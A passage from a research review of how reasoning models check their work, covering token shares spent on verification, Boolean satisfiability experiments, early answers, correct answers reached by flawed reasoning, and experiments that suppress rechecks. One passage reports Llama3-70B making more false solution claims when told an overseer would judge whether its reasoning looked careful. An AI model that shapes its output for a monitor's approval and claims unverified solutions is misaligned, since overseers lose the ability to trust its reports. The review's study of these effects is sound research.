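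Late checking takes its largest share of tokens on easier problems, where models need those tokens least. Across the eight models, text after the first candidate answer took 25% to 63% of tokens on MATH-500 but only 10% to 34% on AIME. Failed traces don't appear to be mostly checks either. In the 62 traces where the model failed on the hardest MATH problems, Belkhiter and colleagues counted about 23 evaluative steps per trace, compared with 139 steps that restated the problem or recalled a definition. If anything crowded out the derivation in those traces, it was more likely this repetition than checking.

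### Checks on the way to the answer

The main evidence in favor of checking comes from ReasoningFlow, the scheme that turns traces into graphs. Lee and colleagues found an average of 19.1 local checks per trace and only 6.1 checks of the final answer. This suggests that most checking happens in the middle of the work, although some of the local checks may have come after the first candidate answer.

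They also examined the cases where the model explicitly corrected an earlier step, and found that the original steps were right 64% of the time and the corrected ones 84%. Of the corrected steps, 20% fed into a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. For example, in one chemistry trace the model adds 16 and 13 for the weight of part of a molecule, then recalculates and gets 16 + 29 = 45, which it uses to choose an answer.

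Researchers who start counting checks at the first candidate miss all of this, because they treat everything before it as derivation. If step 5 of the deriving trace for the remainder problem had wrongly concluded that n and k, rather than n and 2k, leave the same remainder on division by 3, the local check in step 6 would have exposed the mistake. That check uses k = 2 and n = 13, and 2 leaves remainder 2 while 13 leaves remainder 1. After fixing the mistake, the model would have reached 8 as its first candidate, instead of the 13 it would have reached without the check. The method of Kang and colleagues would record only that the first candidate was right and that later text confirmed it, so the benefit of the local check would be counted as first-try accuracy.

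If 5% to 15% of the 19.1 local checks in an average trace were corrective, as in the rechecks that Long and colleagues studied, the trace would contain one to three local corrections. Kang and colleagues found about three to six candidates per trace, which makes two to five transitions. If 2% of those transitions were corrective, there would be only one correction after the first candidate in every 10 to 25 traces. These rates come from different models and labels, so the comparison is approximate, but the difference is large enough that local corrections probably outnumber those made after the first candidate.

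Each local correction may not help much, though. If 64% of the original steps were already right, the model often "corrected" something that was not wrong, and the net improvement was about 20 steps per 100. Some of the corrections may also be labeling errors. Most errors in a trace also do no harm. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. They did not test whether removing the local checks lowered accuracy.

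Reasoning traces for problems about graphs (networks of nodes and connections) also contain a lot of checking before the answer. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used nine tasks, such as finding the largest group of nodes that all connect to one another. They split QwQ-32B's traces into segments at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", then had a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge which segments were checks and which of those checks found an error.

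In responses that contained the correct answer, the model needed at least 88% of its tokens, on average, to reach it for the first time. At most 12% of the text therefore came afterwards. Checks nevertheless took up a substantial part of the traces, so most of them must have come earlier. (Some may have tested wrong candidates, since the researchers looked for the first correct answer, not the first answer of any kind.)

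On most of the tasks, fewer than 30% of the checks found an earlier error, so the rate could still be well above the 5% to 15% for mathematics. These problems also require a model to keep track of dozens of nodes through a long procedure, where one early slip can ruin the result, so even a check that finds an error one time in ten could be worth making. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' conclusion that this checking is "largely ineffective" and causes much of the models' overthinking is therefore too strong.

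### Changes of strategy

Changing strategy could in principle fix a solution that checking can't. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes in over a million traces. Most came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model they trained by reinforcement learning and tested every 50 training steps. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles aside to free a trapped car. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a change of strategy.

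Only 6.3% of all the traces contained a change of strategy. For the small model, traces with a change were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. Most of that gap comes from the mix of tasks, because about 83% of the traces with a change were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, a gap of 18 points. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem and adjusted for how randomly the model picked its words, the gap shrank to about 8 points. Problem difficulty probably explains more than half of the 18-point gap, and some of the rest may arise because models change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. On the crossword clues, traces with a change were correct more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant when traces for the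 same clue were compared.

The low rate may not hold for models that write long traces. In Qwen3-8B, Long and colleagues labeled up to 60% of reflective steps as rethinks, which would be up to one in five of all steps. They counted each step that revisited the plan. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instead asked whether a whole trace contained a clear change, and assumed it did not when the judge was unsure. They also give inconsistent figures for DeepSeek-R1, with 5% of traces in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

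After the small model had answered, they also queried it again with an added line telling it to reconsider and think step by step. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply that the second pass corrected 23% of the wrong answers but also turned 23% of the right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 90% of its answers right would drop to about 72%, so a weak model's gain from reconsidering may not apply to a strong one. Stronger models presumably abandon right answers less often, though, and any second attempt would change some answers.

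### Do checks fill most of the trace?

For most of the models and problems measured so far, the answer is no.

| What was counted | Models and problems | Share of the trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences that people labeled Verify | DeepSeek-R1 on SAT questions | 20% |
| Sentences that people labeled Verify | Several models on olympiad problems | 15% |
| Rechecks, as labeled by GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B on competition problems | Roughly 13–19% of steps |
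| Verification, as labeled by GPT-5.4 | Apriel-Reasoner on AIME 2025 | 8% of steps, or at most 22% with every step labeled "other" |
| All text after the first candidate | Eight models, average of five problem sets | 15–41% of tokens |

None of these measures captures all checking, since sentence labels can miss recalculation and the text after the first candidate answer excludes local checks. ReasoningFlow's counts also suggest that checking takes up less than half of a trace. Its traces average about 200 steps and contain about 25 checks, so even at three steps per check, checking would make up about 38% of the trace.

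Easy problems are the most likely exception. On MATH-500, 63% of Magistral-Small's tokens came after the first candidate answer. If four-fifths of that text was checking, checks filled half of the trace even without counting local checks. For Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, 48% and 49% of tokens came after the first candidate answer. If nearly all of that text was checking, a modest number of local checks could bring the total above half.

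All the measurements in the table except Apriel-Reasoner's describe open models released between January and August 2025, and nearly all concern mathematics. Most of the data on strategy changes come from small models that are even older. Apriel-Reasoner's figures are from 2026 and are no higher than the others, but they cover one model and use a rule that moves repeated checks out of the verification category. Checking may take up quite a different share of the trace in the leading models of late 2026, and in work such as programming, where a model can run a test instead of writing out a check.

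## Do models test candidate answers where they should derive?

Checks fill less than half of most traces, but models could still keep testing candidate answers on tasks that call for an argument. Sourav and Balwani tested for this mismatch most directly, by giving five models logic formulas, some with a solution and some without.

### One assignment or all of them

A Boolean formula combines variables, each of which is either true or false. The formulas in this study are lists of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and it holds if at least one of its parts is true. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false makes every clause hold at once, and unsatisfiable if no assignment does. Here is a small example with three clauses:

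(A or B), (not A or B), (A or not B)

Making A and B both true satisfies all three clauses. Anyone can confirm this by checking each one, regardless of how the model found the assignment. The other three assignments already fail, so adding a fourth clause, (not A or not B), leaves none that works.

| A | B | Clause that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | not A or not B |
| True | False | not A or B |
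| False | True | A or not B |
| False | False | A or B |

Testing all four assignments proves that the longer formula has no solution. But the number of assignments doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. An argument by cases is usually shorter. If B is false, the first clause requires A to be true and the second requires A to be false. If B is true, the third requires A to be true and the fourth requires A to be false. Both cases are impossible, so the formula has no solution. In a larger formula, one such contradiction can exclude thousands of assignments, while a failed test excludes only the one tested unless the model works out why it failed.

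### Formulas that have a solution

The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo2-13B. A separate solver determined the right answers. On a satisfiable formula, a response counted as right only if it gave an assignment that satisfied every clause. A rule-based program labeled each sentence of a trace as planning, assigning values, verifying, backtracking, finalizing or other.

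In 105 cases, Llama3-8B got a formula wrong that Qwen3-14B got right under the same prompt. Verification made up 61% of the sentences in the wrong traces and 49% in the right ones. Both shares are higher than those for mathematics, probably because the verification label includes tests of new assignments, which are part of the search. The wrong traces mentioned about as many of the clauses as the right ones, but they returned more often to a recent pattern of steps and began to give their final answer earlier, 77% of the way through compared with 90%. Sourav and Balwani call this "premature verification collapse".

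The name suggests too much checking, but the totals suggest otherwise. The wrong traces averaged 40 sentences and the right ones 60, which works out at roughly 24 verifying sentences against 29. The larger difference is in everything else, with about 16 other sentences in the wrong traces and 31 in the right ones. Llama3-8B checked slightly less than Qwen3-14B and did only about half as much of everything else combined. (Qwen3-14B's average is exactly 60.00 sentences in two separate comparisons, so the analysis may have ignored anything after the 60th sentence. In that case the right traces were longer still.)

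Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B also differ in style and training, regardless of which one answers correctly. Comparing models from the same family removes some of that difference, and comparing a model's wrong traces with its own correct ones removes most of it. In the table, the cycle rate measures how often a trace returns to a recent pattern of steps, and transition entropy measures how much the type of the next sentence varies.

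| Wrong traces against right traces | Verification | Cycle rate | Transition entropy | Backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B against Qwen3-14B | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Llama3-8B against Llama3-70B | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B against itself | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Llama3-70B against itself | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
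| OLMo2-13B against itself | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.03 / 0.01 |

Within the Llama family, the gap in verification reverses. More repetition and less variety are still statistically detectable in the wrong traces, but the differences are only about 0.01 and 0.03. Within each of the three models, wrong traces contain slightly less verification and cycling than correct ones. Several of these differences are too small to be statistically reliable, but none points toward excess checking. Only backtracking is consistently higher in wrong traces, which is expected when a model runs into trouble. On satisfiable formulas, then, heavy checking distinguishes Llama3-8B from Qwen3-14B, but not wrong traces from correct ones.

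### Formulas that have no solution

The results on unsatisfiable formulas support the mismatch claim much more strongly. Llama3-70B got 53% of satisfiable formulas right but only 16% of unsatisfiable ones. Of its completed responses to the unsatisfiable formulas, 80% included a false claim to have found a solution. Its incorrect traces contained more testing of assignments and less searching for contradictions than its correct ones.

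Sourav and Balwani then gave Llama3-70B a second attempt at 52 formulas for which it had wrongly claimed a solution. In one condition, they told the model only that its earlier answer might be wrong and that it should start again, think carefully and double-check. In the other, they told it to look for a proof by splitting on a variable, following the consequences of each case through the clauses, and checking whether any clause had become impossible to satisfy. It could claim a solution only after verifying a complete assignment against every clause.

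| Attempt | Accuracy | False solutions corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 13.3% | – |
| Plain retry | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Proof-search prompt | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

The request to double-check hardly helped. Llama3-70B also made more false claims when told that an overseer would judge whether its reasoning looked careful, or when asked to appear methodical and check its assumptions. Both prompts stressed appearances, so they are a poor test of the effect of asking only for checks.

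The jump to 85.0% looks like strong evidence that the method was the problem, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers chose which failures to rerun using the solver's labels, which someone using the model on a new formula wouldn't have. They also acknowledge that the proof-search prompt was longer and more detailed than the plain retry prompt.

A more serious weakness seems to be that every formula in the experiment was unsatisfiable, and the proof-search prompt raised that possibility and asked the model to prove it. A model that answered "unsatisfiable" every time would have scored 100%, because only the label was graded, not the argument. The traces changed in the expected direction, with contradiction search rising from 6.6% to 11.0% of sentences. But without a run of the same prompt on satisfiable formulas, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning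 and how much from a greater tendency to answer "unsatisfiable".

The false claims are also failures of checking. Every assignment breaks at least one clause of an unsatisfiable formula, so checking all the clauses accurately would have exposed each false solution. A model that checked accurately but used the wrong method would keep trying assignments until it gave up or ran out of tokens. Llama3-70B instead accepted an assignment that did not work. It may also have needed a different method.

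A reader also could not easily have seen the wrong method in use. Sourav and Balwani tried to distinguish false "unsatisfiable" answers from correct ones by the pattern of steps, leaving out features that give the answer away. With the whole trace, the AUROC was 0.80 for both Llama models and 0.91 for OLMo2-13B. With only the sentences before the answer, it was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. If the models had committed to the wrong method at the start, the pattern of steps should have differed before the answer.

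### Does an early answer replace the derivation?

A model could also avoid deriving by settling on an answer early and using the rest of the trace to confirm it. To find out what a model would guess without reasoning, Dang and colleagues ended the trace immediately and forced an answer, 64 times per question. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right on 3% of the problems, compared with 77% for its answers after reasoning, so it was clearly not just confirming its guesses.

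The guesses still affected what came later. On character counting, logic and AIME problems, the half of traces whose guesses were further from the reasoned answer were 21% to 43% longer than the other half. The first stated answer came at about the same point however far off the guess was, so the extra text came after it. On one AIME problem, R1's guesses were around 20, and it kept reconsidering the correct answer, 211, after deriving it.

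To test whether the guess caused this, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B stated its first answer. The text after that answer shrank by 31% to 53%, and accuracy changed little. On AIME 2024 it rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. They conclude that looking back at the question revives the guess and sets off more reflection. A simpler explanation is that a model without the question has less to check, because it can't test its answer against the question's conditions. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, they trained guesses into the model. They report that wrong guesses lengthened the later reasoning while accurate ones shortened it. On either explanation, the checking comes after a complete derivation and can't have displaced it.

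*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) looks at early answers in a different kind of task, where the model must find the best explanation for a set of evidence, such as a diagnosis or the culprit in a mystery. A language model marked each trace's "anchoring point", the first step that considers the eventual answer. On average across three models, this came halfway through the trace, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one mystery, GPT-5.6-Luna named the thief in the first sentence of one trace and only at the end of another, and was right both times. In a second mystery, a trace that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer both opened by naming a suspect.

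A step counts as considering an answer even if the model argues against that answer, so the anchoring point cannot show when a model made up its mind. It also gives no sign that naming an answer early leads to failure. Right and wrong traces differed more in their use of the evidence than in their anchoring points. Right traces drew on 72% of the observations in the question, against 61% for wrong ones, and also compared the candidates with one another more thoroughly.

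Salimi and colleagues found clearer signs of early commitment when evidence arrived in stages. Eight models received facts about a cyberattack over four to six turns and named the group responsible after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model never changed its answer. Only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went from right to wrong. But the models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The facts also came in a fixed order and included the attacker's profile and motives, so the early turns may have contained much of the useful evidence. The result shows that these models usually kept their first answer when they barely reasoned, but it is weak evidence about what happens in a long trace.

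Moral judgments appear to be another case of shallow checking. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked models for verdicts on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked in three ways, varying the order of verdict and explanation and where the instructions appeared. Of 9,831 traces from Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, 45.8% contained some checking or reconsideration. When checking appeared in all three versions, the verdict stayed the same in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when it appeared in none.

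This could mean that the checks did nothing to settle the question. In the researchers' reading of its traces, QwQ-32B often cycled through alternatives without reaching a consistent conclusion, which supports that view. But they attribute the checking mainly to ambiguity in the dilemmas. When one model checked its verdict on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time. An ambiguous dilemma would produce both more checking and less stable verdicts, even if every check were thorough. The dilemmas also have no agreed right answer to derive, so these traces can't show whether checking replaced derivation.

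### Right answers without a sound derivation

The usual way to score a model counts only whether its answer is right, so a lucky guess followed by a confirming check scores as well as a full derivation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure. It builds on Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Suppose a model writes G responses to a question, C of them have the right answer, and D have both the right answer and sound reasoning. Writing "n choose K" for the number of ways to pick K items from n,

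Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

If 3 of 10 responses reach the right answer but only 1 of them has sound reasoning, Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%, while CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged the reasoning in each response three times.

On AIME problems, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, the original model matched the trained one on Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts gives the right answer. It stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires that attempt's reasoning to be correct, even with 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right one by faulty reasoning.

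One of the problems concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than the squared length of one diagonal in every such rhombus. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, then put the crossing point somewhere other than the origin, and still got the correct answer, 480. Its response contains no check, so it is an example of a lucky answer but not of a model confirming one. The faulty reasoning would have been hard to expose with a check, because the answer is right. Trying a few rhombuses can't confirm 480 either, because the bound has to hold for all of them. Confirming it takes a general argument, much as proving a formula unsatisfiable does.

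Flawed derivations can also survive training that rewards only right answers. Near the end of a training run, the model got most of its training questions right almost every time. But for a typical question in this group, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the right answers. The true share with sound reasoning may be higher, since the judge also penalized missing steps and sometimes contradicted itself. Once every response in a group is right, GRPO gives them all the same score, so it can no longer favor those with sound reasoning.

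Before that point, sound reasoning has a smaller advantage on questions that are easier to guess, so those questions do much less to teach a model to derive. Suppose half the responses reason soundly and are right 90% of the time. If the flawed responses are right 10% of the time, the sound ones get an average score of +0.8. If the flawed responses are right 70% of the time, that average falls to +0.25.

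### Why checking first can help

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, report a result that seems to contradict the mismatch claim. They gave models a problem with a possible answer and asked them to verify that answer before solving the problem step by step. The possible answer was 1 for mathematics problems and a random option for multiple-choice questions. Across eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, this prompt consistently beat an ordinary request to think step by step. The gains were clear on GSM8K and MATH-500 but much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where knowledge matters more. Wu and Yao also report gains with commercial models.

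Testing a wrong answer can help derive the right one. In an invented problem, a pen and a notebook cost $14 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. If the pen costs $1, the notebook costs $11 and the total is $12, which is $2 too low. Working out that total also shows that each extra dollar for the pen adds two dollars to the total, because the notebook's price rises too. The pen must therefore cost $2.

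This fits the finding that the choice of candidate hardly mattered. Using 2025 instead of 1 gave similar results on the mathematics problems. (Supplying the true answer helped a great deal, but a model can copy it.) The responses were 46% longer on GSM8K, 37% longer on MATH-500 and 22% longer on GPQA-Diamond. Wu and Yao did not compare these results with ordinary responses of the same length, so part of the gain may come from writing more.

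They also repeated the procedure, each time giving the model only its previous answer and asking it to verify that answer and solve the problem again. On a limited budget, this worked better than asking the model to review all its earlier reasoning, a method that became much less accurate as the history grew. The benefit seems to depend on deriving the answer again after the check.

Checking contributed to a derivation in the two successful prompts, which helps explain how both results can be true. In verification-first prompting, the model tests a candidate that is probably wrong and then has to derive an answer. The proof-search prompt also asked for checks, and each one settled a case in an argument. Llama3-70B's false solutions came from testing a candidate, accepting it by mistake and stopping there.

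How much a check helps also depends on the type of problem. One failed candidate for the price of the pen reveals an equation that holds for every candidate, whereas a failed assignment usually reveals only a clause that it breaks, and the model must combine many such facts in the right way to prove that no assignment works. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 rarely check their work unasked, so requesting one check adds something new. A reasoning model that already rechecks its answer several times would probably gain less.

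### How far the mismatch claim holds

As expected if the claim is right, the Llama and OLMo models proposed assignments for formulas that have no solution and got them wrong. Llama3-70B, the only model given the proof-search prompt, did much better when told to argue by cases. These results are reasonable evidence that these models test candidate answers where they should derive, though poor checking and the hint in the prompt could explain much of the pattern.

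However, none of them is a reasoning model. The only models in the study trained to reason at length, the two Qwen3 models, solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas. The claim is therefore unproven for reasoning models, and the only direct evidence counts against it, at least at these levels of difficulty. Reasoning models might still test candidates on harder formulas, or on mathematics problems that ask for a bound or a proof of impossibility.

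A fair test would use equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, hard enough that a reasoning model fails on about half of them. One prompt would recommend arguing by cases, another of the same length would recommend testing assignments, and neither would hint at the answer. The claim would gain support if arguing by cases raised accuracy on the unsatisfiable formulas without making the model reject satisfiable ones.

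## Would a model solve more if it checked less?

A model can use the right method and still fail because it runs out of tokens. The budget claim is that checking causes some of these failures. The test is to remove checks under a fixed token budget and see whether the model solves more problems. Hard problems matter most for this test because those are the ones where models run out of tokens.

Removing checks can help only the traces that would otherwise run slightly over the token limit. Suppose a model has a limit of 32,000 tokens and checks take up 10% of every trace. A trace that needs 35,000 tokens with its checks needs 31,500 without them, so it now fits. A trace that needs 60,000 with its checks still runs out, and one that needs 12,000 ends at 10,800 with the same answer.

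If accuracy stays level while traces get shorter, most of the tokens saved came from traces that already had tokens to spare. The checks removed from those traces were wasteful, but they weren't crowding out problem-solving. Accuracy could also stay level if removing checks let some traces reach the right answer before running out of tokens but made others miss errors that a check would have caught. Average accuracy over all traces can't separate these two effects.

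### Suppressing rechecks

Long and colleagues use a program to interrupt checks while the model is writing. A small classifier reads each sentence and detects when the model starts to recheck an earlier result. The program then looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 that GPT-5 had labeled as necessary or unnecessary. If more than 80% of those 30 were labeled unnecessary, the program inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking and to move on to the next step. A bare "No need to check" often led to another attempt to check. In a simpler version, the program inserts the sentence at every recheck it detects.

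| Model | Rechecks suppressed | Tokens | Accuracy, all five problem sets | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | All | −11.4% | −1.4 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Selected | −8.6% | +0.5 | −1.7 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | All | −11.0% | −2.5 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Selected | −7.8% | −0.9 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| QwQ-32B | All | −12.7% | −1.7 | −0.4 | −4.4 |
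| QwQ-32B | Selected | −8.9% | +0.6 | +4.2 | −2.9 |

(Accuracy changes are in percentage points. The paper advertises savings of up to 20.3%, but that figure comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH-500. The selective version saved at most 16.8%.)

Suppressing all rechecks lowered accuracy in all six AIME comparisons, by 2.4 points on average. AIME has the longest traces, so suppression should have helped most there if rechecks were crowding out solutions. Selective suppression left average AIME accuracy unchanged, with three gains and three losses. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the individual changes mean little, but there is no sign that the freed tokens improved accuracy.

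### Blocking "wait"

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to suppress reflections that only affirm what the model has already written. They noticed that models assign a lower probability to the first word of these reflections than to the first word of others. Their method therefore blocks "wait" whenever its probability falls below a threshold, and raising the threshold blocks it more often. The method needs no classifier or training.

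Removing an affirming reflection is not always harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to count the ways to shelve 3 math books and 5 English books with each subject kept together. The model affirms 4,320 in its reflection, but the right answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, so the model needs a better check here.

Liu and colleagues tested five models on four problem sets with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. The settings they highlight shortened the models' output by 8.4% to 18.7%, and average accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the original. But they chose a different threshold for each model after seeing the results, and accuracy on AIME 2024, the hardest set, fell in four of the five models. Averaging the five models at each threshold avoids choosing thresholds this way.

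| Threshold | Tokens on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No blocking | 13,728 | 62.3% |
| 0.1 | −2.6% | 63.0% |
| 0.3 | −3.8% | 63.3% |
| 0.5 | −8.3% | 61.3% |
| 0.7 | −10.3% | 61.7% |
| 0.9 | −11.8% | 59.4% |

Light blocking may help a little, although a gain of one point on 30 problems could easily be chance. Heavy blocking frees the most tokens but gives the worst accuracy, and all five models score below their starting point. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrote the longest traces on AIME, so it probably ran out of tokens most often. At the highest threshold, its traces became 14% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 31.7% to 28.3%.

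This test is less precise than the one by Long and colleagues, because models also use "wait" to introduce new ideas and can check without it. Some of the lost accuracy may come from preventing models from changing strategy. But if tokens were scarce, freeing more than a tenth of them should still have produced some visible gain.

### Stopping at the first answer

Kang and colleagues cut the trace off instead of editing it. They trained one small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B writes them, and another to predict from the question alone whether later reflection is likely to correct a mistake. If the prediction is no, the program stops the reasoning at the first candidate. Otherwise it stops at the third.

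This method cut tokens by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points on average. The drop in accuracy ranged from 1.4 points on MATH-500 to 5.0 on AIME 2025. Always stopping at the first candidate cut tokens by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues could also adjust how readily the two small models trigger a stop. One setting cut tokens by 12.0% and accuracy by about 1 point, while another cut tokens by 40.7% and accuracy by 8.1 points.

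Most of this drop in accuracy could come from wrong first answers that the model would have corrected if it had kept writing. In the earlier analysis, continuing past the first candidate answer raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. Always stopping there lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by slightly more than 3.5 points, so the detector may also have stopped some traces at a number that was not a candidate answer.

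Early stopping also can't show that checks crowd out a first derivation, because the program stops the model only after that derivation is complete. Stopping early could raise accuracy only if the model would otherwise have abandoned a right answer or run out of tokens before giving it. On balance, Qwen3-8B gained accuracy by continuing.

### What the model was doing when it ran out

The three removal experiments mostly tested models with generous token limits. The traces that Li and colleagues analyzed with ARBOR had much tighter ones. Qwen3-8B could write only 8,192 tokens on ZebraLogic and the 24 Game, and 16,000 on PlanBench. On ZebraLogic, 27% of its traces reached the limit before it answered, and these made up nearly all of its failures there.

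ARBOR's reasoning-state tree makes it possible to measure how much text different faults account for. In the table, the direct share is the percentage of all tokens that are in the faulty steps. The follow-on share is the typical percentage of a trace that the fault leads to, such as the text between leaving a workable branch and returning to it.

| What the model does | Direct cost | Follow-on cost | Odds ratio, wrong answer | Odds ratio, running out |
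| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rechecks a result when nothing has changed | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Derives the same result again | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Derives from a hypothesis it has rejected | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| Leaves a workable branch | 0.3% | 20.8% | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Rejects a workable branch for a false reason | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Derives something its results don't permit | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.90 | 1.83 |
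| Searches or checks further after leaving a correct solution | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Repeated checks appeared in 82% of traces, but on ZebraLogic they took up only 0.7% of the tokens, or about 60 tokens in a trace that used its full budget. Removing them would rarely give the model enough room to finish a puzzle. However, the 1.2% figure does not include first checks, which can also be needless.

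The odds of a wrong answer are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. An odds ratio divides the odds for traces that contain a fault by the odds for traces that don't. If 20 of 100 traces without a repeated check end in a wrong answer, their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 0.37, the odds for traces with a repeated check are about 0.09, or about 8 wrong answers in 100. Li and colleagues adjusted these ratios for the task and for trace length. For wrong answers, they left out the traces that ran out of tokens.

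We can't conclude from this that repeated checks prevent wrong answers, because a model that has found a solution has something to recheck, while one that is still searching often does not. This is clearest in the 24 Game, where the prompt told the model to verify before answering that it had used every number once and that the result was 24. Across the three tasks, 60% of repeated checks came in the last third of the trace. Comparing traces on the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but the ratio remains low, at 0.48, because the successful traces are still the ones with a solution to recheck.

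The last row of the table is an extreme case of this selection effect. Leaving a correct solution is a bad idea, but only a trace that has already reached one can contain this fault, so most traces that contain it end well, and its ratio is 0.08.

Selection also affects the ratio of 0.45 for running out of budget, because a model that is rechecking its solution is usually close to finishing. The ratios therefore can't prove that repeated checks are harmless, but the simplest version of the budget claim is wrong for these traces, since those that ran out were not the ones with the most rechecking.

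### Dead ends

Traces that ran out of tokens contained far more work on dead ends, branches from which no correct solution could be reached. On ZebraLogic, dead ends took up 58% of the tokens in these traces, compared with 25% in traces that finished. When Li and colleagues compared traces on the same question, the typical trace that ran out had about twice as many tokens in dead ends as the one that finished (5,065 against 2,588 on ZebraLogic), while the number of tokens in faulty steps differed by only a few hundred.

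Dead-end text includes some checks. ARBOR classifies steps by the branch they belong to, so even a first check counts as dead-end text if it falls in a dead-end branch. But removing that check would leave the model in the same branch, with only a little more room for other steps.

Li and colleagues also estimated how many of the traces that ran out of tokens could have finished without their repetition. They compared the amount of fault-free text in each trace with the amount the model needed to finish another attempt at the same question. If the repeated steps had used enough tokens to cover the shortfall, they counted the trace as one that could have finished. Only 9 of 441 traces (2.0%) met this test. In 421 of the 441, the model had already written as much fault-free text as the finished attempt needed, so it failed because it was taking a wrong approach, not because repetition had left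 it too few tokens.

This is the closest we have to a direct test of the budget claim, and the result counts against the claim, but the test has two gaps. First, it counts needless first checks as fault-free text, so a trace full of them would look as if the model had already done enough work. Second, the estimate requires a finished attempt at the same puzzle for comparison, and only 179 of the roughly 780 ZebraLogic traces that ran out of tokens had one. This excludes the puzzles on which the model ran out every time, where tokens may have been scarcest.

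The quality of checks seems to matter more than their quantity. On ZebraLogic, when the model made a deduction that its earlier results did not justify, it never checked the step in 59% of cases and caught the error at the first check in only 5%. In the rest, it checked the faulty step and accepted it. Checks can also wrongly reject workable branches. After Qwen3-8B rejected one for a false reason, it returned to that branch in only 5% of cases. The typical detour took up 37.5% of the trace, so one wrong check can waste many more tokens than all the repeated checks in a trace use.

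### Losing a correct solution

The clearest exception is failed traces in which the model had already reached a complete and correct solution. These made up 17.7% of failed traces across the three tasks, and 30.8% on the 24 Game. In one 24 Game trace, the model has to make 24 from 4, 6, 10 and 11. It finds (4 × 6) × (11 − 10), which is correct, then considers arranging the parentheses differently. It confirms that the expression is valid, but a few steps later starts trying other combinations, beginning with 11 + 10.

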